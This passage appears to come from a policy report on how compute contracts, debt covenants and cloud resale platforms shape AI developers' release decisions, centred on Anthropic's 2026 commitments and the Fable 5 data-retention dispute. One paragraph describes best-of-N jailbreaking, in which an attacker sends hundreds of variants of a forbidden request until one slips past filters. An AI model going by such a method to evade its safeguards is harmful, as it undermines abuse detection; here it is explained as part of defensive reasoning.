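Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer, because it has promised each of them a minimum payment however much it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argued that suppliers can demand such long commitments because developers need access to their machines, though the suppliers also take risks when they build the capacity.

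A contract like this is probably safer for release decisions than the SpaceX agreements. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to launch a model sooner, it couldn't simply threaten to end the contract on 90 days' notice. It would have to find a breach or use as leverage something the contract doesn't guarantee, such as early delivery of new chips, which Anthropic is growing fast enough to want badly. Anthropic has also given up its own threat to take its business elsewhere, in Amazon's case until 2036.

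The published terms are clearer about when Anthropic may leave than about when its suppliers may cut off service. They don't make clear whether Amazon or Google could suspend part of the service over a safety concern or a breach of their rules. A long suspension could do as much damage as a cancellation.

### Amazon and Parler

In January 2021, days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon used its power to suspend a customer when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon said it had told Parler about 98 posts that encouraged violence over several weeks and that Parler couldn't moderate its users reliably. It gave Parler little more than a day's warning.

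Parler sued in the federal court in Seattle and asked the judge, Barbara Rothstein, to order Amazon to restore the service. It argued that the contract required 30 days' notice before Amazon could end the service for a breach. Rothstein refused on 21 January, pointing to other clauses that let Amazon suspend or end the service immediately if a customer broke the agreement. She noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking it. Parler also claimed that Amazon had acted to help Twitter, a rival social network and another Amazon customer, but Rothstein found very little evidence of this.

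The judge's ruling decided only whether Amazon had to restore the service while the case continued. Parler dropped the federal suit in March and filed another in state court, but a quick return to service mattered more to it than the final judgment. Parler was offline for about five weeks, and its chief executive said that other suppliers, including its text-message and email services, had dropped it on the same day.

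Anthropic is in a much stronger position than Parler was. It has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, and Amazon would hurt its own investment by cutting it off. Still, the Parler case shows that a host can cut off a customer within days, while the customer's legal claim takes months or years. It also shows that a host may push for more caution than its customer wants. An AI developer whose model helped with a serious crime could face similar pressure, and might restrict the model to keep its access to computing power.

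### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might favour their own AI models in pricing and placement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that suppliers could reduce, reprice or end its access to computing power.

RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports of a leaked version of the filing, said that Anthropic was struggling to secure enough capacity from the three companies because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. This would be evidence of actual pressure, but it is second-hand, and the general chip shortage could be a simpler explanation. Hood's remarks suggest that Microsoft's own customers were waiting too. To show that rivalry made a difference, Anthropic would need evidence that a customer of similar size with no competing model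 got machines sooner.

Unlike ordinary suppliers, Amazon and Google have conflicting interests in Anthropic's launches. As investors and resellers, they generally gain when a new Claude model sells well, but as developers of competing models, they may gain if the launch is late or the service is slow. It isn't obvious which interest would be stronger. A supplier with a competing model can slow a launch without threatening anyone, by delivering new machines a little later.

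### Limits caused by a shortage of machines

Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. It has handled this partly by limiting each customer's use of Claude. After the SpaceX deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying customers. It also stopped lowering the limits at busy times and raised the limits for software that sends requests to its Opus models, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Some heavy users were already moving to OpenAI's Codex before these changes.

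The higher limits are unusually direct evidence that a supply contract can change the terms on which people use a model. Anthropic presumably wanted to raise the limits anyway, so the change isn't evidence that SpaceX asked for anything. But if SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic might have to lower the limits again or take machines from research.

OpenAI has faced similar shortages:

- In November 2023 it stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus for about a month after demand surged.
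- In February 2025 it launched GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month and made those on cheaper plans wait. Altman said the company had run out of GPUs.
- In March 2025 it delayed a popular image generator for free users and limited how many pictures others could make.
- In August 2025 Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity.

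In the first of these cases, OpenAI was allowed to use only Microsoft's cloud. By 2025 it had more choice of providers but still ran short of computing power, which suggests that the general shortage mattered more than Microsoft's exclusive rights. No public evidence shows that Microsoft withheld chips to influence a launch.

A shortage of computing power often counteracts commercial pressure by delaying models that investors want on sale. It also favours customers who pay more. A developer may release a model in stages to conserve computing power, and outsiders may mistake this for caution. A developer might also blame a shortage for a delay that has another cause, since a shortage suggests that its products are popular.

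Safety work also needs computing power. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI studying how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A developer under financial pressure could give safety tests too little computing power when the same machines also serve customers and train the next model.

### Several suppliers, several chips and direct leases

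Anthropic's main protection is to buy computing power from many companies and use many types of chip. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), the company has built software that spreads work across all of them, which it says lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. This makes it easier to leave a supplier, although the prospectus doesn't state what share of its work could move, or how fast.

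Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceX's share would be $37 billion, or 36%. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, and most of the rest went to research and training. By this rough calculation, Anthropic could lose SpaceX entirely and still serve its customers by cutting back research, if those proportions held. SpaceX's share of the computing power is probably below 36%, because machines rented for short terms tend to cost more.

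This would protect the models already on sale but delay the next one. SpaceX therefore has less power over today's products than its share of the machines implies, and more over when the next model launches, as Pfeffer and Salancik's theory would suggest.

Using several suppliers protects a developer less when all of them are short of machines. Anthropic is unlikely to keep much capacity idle for an emergency. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the company warns investors its other facilities might not make up for the loss of a large one. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer, but points out that signed contracts don't guarantee data centres with power and permits.

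Anthropic is also trying to rely less on cloud providers. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and electricity and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. If a landlord ended its lease, Anthropic would still have the chips. A landlord that doesn't make AI models also has no reason to slow Claude down. Capefearadvisors describes one such agreement, a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf in Kentucky.

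TeraWulf will deliver that site during 2027 and 2028, so much of it may arrive too late if SpaceX leaves in the spring. Many of the chips will be TPUs, which Google designs, so Google may keep some influence over later supplies. Anthropic leases a large share of the TPUs through Broadcom, under contracts that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. Broadcom therefore can't take the chips back just because it dislikes a launch, but it might be able to if Anthropic stopped paying.

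## Debt and fixed payment commitments

Fixed payments can push a developer to launch a model sooner, even if no creditor asks for a launch or knows the model exists. The payments fall due on dates the developer agreed to years earlier, and if sales don't cover them, the developer needs savings, new investors or creditors willing to wait.

### How a bill can hurry a launch

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the total of the three minimums at $276.2 billion, but notes that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. A late data centre therefore postpones the payments, but Anthropic still owes them on schedule if its own model is late.

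In a hypothetical example, a new model would bring in $400 million a month and need machines that rent for $150 million a month. If the developer pays only for the machines it uses, each month of delay costs it $250 million, which is the lost revenue minus the saved rent. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines, so each month of delay costs it the full $400 million.

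That figure is a little too high, because the developer can use the spare machines for other work. Anthropic manages all its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Machines meant for a delayed model could run research or the extra safety tests that caused the delay.

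A developer can also avoid long commitments by renting machines for short periods, but it pays more for them. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second, and gave $5 billion of short-term computing capacity as a main reason (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026)). In effect, a developer can pay extra every month so that delaying deployment later would cost it less.

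### Covenants, defaults and chains of defaults

A lender can sometimes demand far more than the payment a borrower has missed. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are conditions that give the lender new powers if the borrower breaks them. A company might promise to keep $500 million in cash, to earn a minimum revenue each quarter, or not to borrow more without permission. Lenders check maintenance covenants regularly, usually every quarter, so a company can break one just because its sales fall. Incurrence covenants apply only when the company takes a particular step, such as borrowing again.

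Breaking a covenant is a default even if the company has made every payment. The lender can then usually stop lending, charge more interest, seize the assets that secure the loan, or demand immediate repayment of the whole loan (acceleration). Lenders often prefer to waive the breach in return for a fee or stricter terms, because a company in crisis may repay less than one that keeps operating. In those talks, a lender would naturally ask when revenue will recover, which is close to asking for a launch date if the developer has a finished model waiting for more tests.

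One default can also trigger others. Suppose a company owes $100 million to one bank and $900 million to another, and the second loan has a cross-default clause, which treats a default on any other large debt as a default on that loan. If the company breaks a covenant with the first bank, the second can also demand its money, so the company could have to repay $1 billion early instead of $100 million. A cross-acceleration clause is milder because it takes effect only if the first bank demands early repayment. Leases can contain similar clauses, so a developer that defaults on a loan may also lose the machines it leases.

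*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes make a delay easier at first, since Anthropic could keep the chips without spending cash, but they leave it with a larger debt afterwards.

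Google's funding is tied more directly to sales. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of it conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Amazon's $15 billion of financing depends instead on how much computing capacity Anthropic reaches, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If a delayed launch caused Anthropic to miss one of Google's targets, it might lose further funding, but the condition is weaker than a loan covenant because it wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to repay money it had already received.

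### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic has little conventional debt. At the end of September 2026 it owed $6.2 billion, all of it in convertible notes that Amazon can exchange for shares. It can borrow up to $15 billion more from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley, and up to $77 billion in further convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google (The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026)). Anthropic may never borrow the full amounts.

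Special-purpose companies have borrowed much more to buy chips that Anthropic rents. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Broadcom announced another, for $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Anthropic doesn't owe this money itself, but its rent is meant to repay most of it.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are larger still. On 10 November it disclosed commitments of $900.9 billion running to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer. On 2 November it had given a total of $895.4 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

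Credit rating agencies have mixed views of Anthropic, which has large cash holdings but also large bills. In June the smaller agency KBRA rated it BB+, one notch below the investment-grade rating that many pension funds and insurers require. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that KBRA had no figures for free cash flow and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which would be repaid only after the senior debt. The junior debt paid about 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the senior debt.

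By late November, junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals was yielding more than 10%, and bond managers expected the three largest agencies to rate the company one or two notches below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). An investment-grade rating would let Anthropic borrow in an $8.6 trillion bond market, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk bonds (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*). If two of the three agencies gave it that rating, Anthropic would also be freed from the guarantees and security it gave the Morgan Stanley group. A company that wants a better rating has a reason to avoid weak quarterly results, although nobody has reported that this affected a launch.

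OpenAI's obligations are harder to determine. It has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware, so outsiders can't check a full list of its contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) put OpenAI's cloud investment commitment at $1.4 trillion, but that figure included plans as well as contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia, for instance, began in September 2025 as a letter of intent. The more recent estimate of over $730 billion also mixes firm and possible spending. The $250 billion OpenAI promised to spend on Azure is probably the firmest large sum, since both companies announced it as a commitment. OpenAI also arranged a $4 billion credit line with banks in October 2024, but its current debt is not public.

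### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in autumn 2026 gave figures for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The figures grew partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, but the reports also counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the Reuters and MarketWatch figures, UA.News breaks down Fortune's, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's.

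| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September, from a confidential draft | Expected spending over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| Over $600 billion | Wall Street Journal, October, from a later draft | About $450 billion in cloud contracts and over $160 billion in chip leases through Broadcom |
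| $542–567 billion | Fortune, from the public prospectus | $417 billion in agreements with suppliers, plus $125–150 billion for capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's own sum, 26 October | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

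Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use, but it doesn't exactly match what the company must pay. It leaves out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without a fixed price (National Law Review, 2026). If it counts the SpaceX agreements in full, it also includes up to $120.5 billion that Anthropic could mostly avoid paying by giving 90 days' notice in 2027.

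### What a three-month delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion it had first told investors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and about the same at the end of September. If delaying a flagship model by three months cut revenue for the quarter by 10%, because some customers waited or went to a competitor, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of its cash and short-term investments. A 30% fall would cost $5.1 billion, or 3.9%.

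Anthropic has since sold 956 million new shares in November at $83 each, for $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and raised another $26 billion privately. The larger loss is about 2% of the total raised.

The loss could be greater than these figures. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third. If it grew that much again, 30% of the next quarter's sales would be $7.5 billion. Some customers might also never come back. Losing 30% of sales for a year would cost about $20 billion at the third-quarter rate, roughly 15% of the money Anthropic held in September.

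The effect of a delay depends on Anthropic's bills as well as its lost sales. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages $17.7 billion a quarter, which is more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue. After a 30% fall, revenue would be $5.8 billion a quarter short of those bills, before wages and other costs. Anthropic's cash could cover that gap for more than five years if the bills stayed the same, but by its 2 November figures, its commitments will average about $116 billion a year, or $29 billion a quarter, between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic can easily afford a delay in 2026, but the same delay in 2029 could be dangerous if sales hadn't grown a great deal.

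A hypothetical developer has quarterly revenue of $1,000 million and quarterly costs of $1,200 million, nearly all of them fixed. It has $1,200 million in cash, enough for three months' costs, and a $2,000 million loan with a covenant that requires revenue of at least $850 million every quarter.

If a delay cuts the developer's revenue by 10%, to $900 million, the developer meets the covenant and its cash falls to $900 million. If the delay cuts revenue by 30%, to $700 million, the developer still has $700 million in cash at the end of the quarter, enough to cover the delay. But it has broken the covenant, so the lender may demand repayment of $2,000 million, almost three times the developer's remaining cash.

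| Case | Revenue lost | Share of cash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10% fall | $1.7 billion | 1.3% | Affordable |
| Anthropic, 30% fall | $5.1 billion | 3.9% | Affordable |
| Invented developer, 10% fall | $100 million | 8% | Covenant met |
| Invented developer, 30% fall | $300 million | 25% | Covenant broken, whole loan may fall due |

In the worst case, the hypothetical developer loses $100 million a month, so it can delay release for up to six weeks within one quarter without breaking the covenant. It could delay for the full three months if it started halfway through a quarter, because the loss would then be split into $150 million in each of two quarters, the most the covenant allows. The length of the safety tests would therefore depend on the lender's calendar, which is unrelated to the model's risks.

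Anthropic has enough cash for years of weak sales, and any covenant on its bank credit line would have little force while it hasn't borrowed from the banks. These conditions, rather than its size, protect its control over deployment. A developer a tenth as large with the same ratio of cash to fixed bills could have as much control, but one as large as Anthropic could lose it by spending its cash and then borrowing under a revenue covenant.

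### What lenders do after a breach

Economists have examined how lenders use these powers, though not at AI companies. In 2008, Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts published a study of American companies with loans from 1994 to 2005 whose covenants set a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They compared companies just below a limit with companies just above it, which were probably alike in most other ways. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of a company's capital, a drop of about 13% from its earlier level. The cuts were concentrated at companies where lenders had more reason to distrust managers or found the business harder to judge.

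In 2012, Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi examined the official filings of all American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10% and 20% reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. Breaches usually don't end in bankruptcy. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, invested less, reduced their debts and payouts to shareholders, and changed chief executives more often. Lenders wrote tighter restrictions into the revised agreements. On average, the companies' profits and share prices then improved, so the lenders' interventions may have corrected bad management.

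These studies are good evidence that creditors can change a company's decisions long before it misses a payment. But they don't measure product launches, and pressure from creditors could either delay or speed up an AI developer's releases. A lender that insisted on less investment would slow the training of the next model, but it would probably also want the developer to sell its existing models faster, including any still waiting for safety tests.

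The findings apply poorly to Anthropic because it currently has little debt and owes most of it to business partners. Its large obligations are leases and purchase contracts, which neither study examined. The findings would apply better to a smaller developer with bank loans, especially because outsiders find AI companies hard to judge. The improvement in share prices is also less reassuring in this case because, like Hart's measure of efficiency, it leaves out harm to people outside the company.

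### When the data centre is the borrower

The findings on covenants apply somewhat better to the companies that rent machines to developers. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI computing, finances much of its equipment through subsidiaries that borrow against the chips and customer contracts. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI. It has also signed a contract with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, according to capefearadvisors.

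If such a subsidiary defaulted, its lenders could take control of the chips and of the contract with the developer. They would usually want to keep a paying customer, because the rent repays the loan. But they could refuse to finance the next delivery of machines or, once a contract ended, sell the equipment to someone else. A developer that had planned a launch around that delivery would have no contract with the lenders who made the decision. Before its listing in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that it had broken some terms of a large loan from Blackstone and others, although it had not missed a payment. The lenders waived the breaches, as one would expect from the research on covenants.

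In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026), the researcher Claudia Koon Ghee Wee argues that a customer's contract may promise a reliable service without securing the money to keep it running if the supplier fails. One example is a data-centre project in Louisiana, for which a separate company borrowed $27.3 billion and Meta agreed to lease the buildings. The published terms cover how investors get their money back if the leases end, but not whether the services in the buildings could continue.

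Two ordinary hosting companies failed without much disruption only because someone provided funding. In October 2022, a British court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which served public bodies, and the government provided £20 million in working capital while customers moved elsewhere. When the American data-centre operator Cyxtera entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023, some of its lenders offered up to $200 million, and it reported no interruption. Wee uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the money that is missing when nobody pays in time.

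Both companies were much smaller than the suppliers of leading AI developers, and their customers could find other hosts. Replacing tens of thousands of AI chips during a shortage would take longer. The op-ed is mainly about keeping hospitals and banks supplied, but its argument also applies to withdrawing a model. If a developer itself went bankrupt, a court could approve the sale of its models to repay creditors. The buyer would then decide who could use them and might not keep the developer's safety rules.

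### Does circular investment reduce the pressure?

Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, which might leave it freer to make release decisions, because a supplier that owns shares in a developer, as Amazon does, has little interest in driving it into default. Critics object to these "circular deals", Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have yet to fulfil, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Suppliers that depend so heavily on two customers would probably rather let one pay late than lose it, and Broadcom has already agreed to accept notes in place of rent.

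Ojha (2026), in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, adds that the deals rest on real demand because customers wanted more Claude Code than Anthropic could supply. This fairly answers the charge that suppliers are creating artificial sales for themselves. But strong demand also makes a delay more expensive, because more customers are waiting to pay.

The help is also limited. The $77 billion in notes that Anthropic may still issue is less than 9% of its $900.9 billion in commitments, and some of its partners' money depends on revenue or capacity targets. A partner that owns shares and collects rent also gains from faster growth, so it may tolerate a late payment but still be unhappy if a model release is delayed.

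Circular investment works best when one developer has a bad quarter while its partners are doing well. If demand for AI fell everywhere, developers' sales, suppliers' share prices and the resale value of chips would fall together. Anthropic's partners would then have less to lend just as it needed more, and Broadcom might have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

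## Selling models through a cloud provider's platform

Cloud providers also sell developers' models to their own customers. On a service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider may run the model, hold the text that customers send and decide whether customers have broken the rules. In that case, the developer's conditions of release work only as well as the provider enforces them.

### Sales and fees

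Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $2.16 billion, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in fees, about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. At the end of 2025, the cloud platforms were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that disputes or delays in those collections could hurt its cash flow.

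If a platform dropped Claude, some of its customers would buy from Anthropic directly. Anthropic keeps about $84 of every $100 in platform sales after the fee. If 60% of that spending moved to direct sales, Anthropic would receive $60, which is $24 less than before, ignoring computing costs. It would receive the same amount as before if about 84% moved.

But many customers may not move. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that adding another supplier trusted with data is hard work for large firms, which have to notify their own customers and change their contracts. Some might prefer to switch to another model on the same platform. Bedrock, for example, also sells models from OpenAI and Amazon.

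Anthropic still sets Claude's prices on these platforms and contracts directly with customers. It therefore counts the full sale as revenue and the platform's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could affect how hard they try to sell Claude.

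### One request sent two ways

A programmer at a bank wants Claude Fable 5.2 to look for security holes in the bank's payment software. The bank can send the request directly to Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock.

A bank that buys directly from Anthropic opens an account with the company, which can ask for any proof of identity it wants. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform, the bank uses its existing AWS account. Anthropic requires new Bedrock customers to fill in a form with their intended use and a website address, but AWS grants access as soon as they submit it, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. A student can give the address of a personal project. One of Bedrock's two connection points doesn't require the form.

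According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that customer verification varies by channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do security work, but Google Cloud doesn't support it. The limit on who may use the Mythos models does apply on every platform.

Anthropic's rules on acceptable use apply on both routes. A Bedrock customer accepts Anthropic's licence by using the model for the first time, and must also follow Amazon's rules. AWS advises companies that want to read the licence first to block the model until they have.

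Anthropic runs the model and stores the text when customers buy access from it directly, but AWS does both when they use Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps requests and answers for Fable models for up to 30 days and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

These arrangements determine who can see misuse. Anthropic's automated systems scan the text it holds, and a small group of approved staff can read flagged text. On Bedrock, AWS's systems scan the text and AWS staff may read what is flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Under an older version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic received usage data and notices of harmful content, but not customers' text. Since June 2026, AWS may also give Anthropic metadata (details about a request) for certain products such as Claude Code, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). An attacker who divided the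 work between Bedrock, Google and a direct Anthropic account would leave part of the evidence with each company.

Anthropic can close the account of a customer who buys from it directly. On Bedrock, AWS's platform for selling models, AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or ignores its questions. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access for everyone on Bedrock. AWS did so, but a developer that has to ask can't be sure how quickly a provider will act in a less urgent case.

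The bank pays Anthropic if it buys directly and AWS if it buys through AWS. The table covers Fable models and adds Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, based on Google Cloud's rules and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| | Direct | Amazon Bedrock | Google-managed | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
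| Customer signs up with | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| Usage rules | Anthropic's | Anthropic's and Amazon's | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic's, plus Azure Marketplace terms |
| Stores the text | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| Reviews flagged text | Anthropic | Amazon | Google, possibly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Can cut off a customer | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Anthropic or Microsoft |
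| Collects payment | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |

Google also sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it runs, which can differ from Anthropic's. A cloud provider can therefore influence when customers lose access to a model, as well as when they first get it. Microsoft follows Anthropic's dates.

A developer can sell through a cloud provider and still run the model itself, as Anthropic does on Foundry. Amazon and Google now offer similar versions of Claude alongside the ones they run themselves. In these versions, the cloud provider handles sign-in and billing, and Anthropic does the rest. AWS says its Anthropic-run version gets new Claude models on the day Anthropic launches them.

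Some customers prefer the cloud provider to run the model. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer who expected German companies to object to Anthropic operating Claude on Foundry and said OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models itself, under its own right to deploy them. A developer that wants to monitor its customers closely may therefore lose sales to one that leaves monitoring to the cloud provider.

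### The data rules that came with Claude Fable 5

Many business customers had arranged for zero data retention, which means nobody stores their requests or the model's answers. In April 2026, AWS still told Bedrock customers that its abuse checks were fully automated and that no one saw their text.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring every platform to keep requests and answers for 30 days. The rule overrode the zero-retention agreements that customers had negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years.

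Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retaining data helps with safety because some attacks only become visible across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the filters. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who made 300 would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The blocked attempts would be easy to recognise as an attack if someone had kept them. Anthropic also wanted to detect espionage, extortion and, as it later explained, the use of stolen passwords.

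At first, Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their text with Anthropic. AWS warned them that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Securosis, a security research firm, quoted the notice and argued that Bedrock had lost its neutrality. InfoQ described settings companies could use to block any model that kept data. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft also balked at the policy. thezvi lists Fable's data problems among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, along with disappointing models and stronger competition.

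In August OpenAI began testing a system that sends the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the customer's text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers can keep the data on their own machines or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys they control.

AWS removed the language about sending customers' text to Anthropic from its terms in early September, according to ConductAtlas. It still offers the old sharing setting, which no longer shares anything. The position on Google's platform is less clear. Anthropic said in July that the text stayed in Google's cloud, but in August Google was still telling customers in its documentation to let it share the text with Anthropic.

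Anthropic announced a broader compromise in September, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers and its three cloud partners. Eligible customers will be able to keep the 30-day record in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems will scan the record and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff will investigate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative.

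The new system gives up some of the original protection. It should work well if a criminal steals a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the criminal, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker, so its effectiveness depends heavily on who qualifies. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with nothing stored, which AWS plans to allow until 31 December 2026. For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the search for patterns that it had called necessary. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its filters still check each request as it arrives, and the company can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

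The change isn't clear evidence that cloud providers overruled Anthropic, since banks and hospitals would probably have objected even if they had bought Claude directly. AWS's role suggests provider influence more strongly, because AWS sells Bedrock partly on the promise that customers' data stays within AWS's systems, and the revised terms restored that promise. But Anthropic also kept a condition that AWS has to enforce, by blocking Fable models on Bedrock for customers who refuse review and have no exemption.

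### Cloud providers as a checkpoint for regulators

Governments could also use cloud providers to check developers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, proposes that the law require companies that rent out compute to secure AI systems against theft, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules.

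A provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data. It already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and can often tell training from inference by how the customer uses them. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while inference rises and falls with users' requests. If a customer ran 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each did a million billion calculations a second, the total would be about 10²⁶ calculations. That was the level at which a 2023 order by US President Joe Biden required developers to report on their models. A regulator could use the total to decide which developers to question, though it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

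Existing law requires less of cloud providers. US sanctions forbid them to serve certain people and organisations. In January 2021 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for checking foreign cloud customers' identities. The department proposed rules in January 2024 that would have made providers collect names, addresses and payment details, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which was the basis for the reporting requirement, and the department had not issued final rules by the middle of that year. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates the companies that supply and use AI systems, and doesn't specifically require cloud providers to check who rents their chips.

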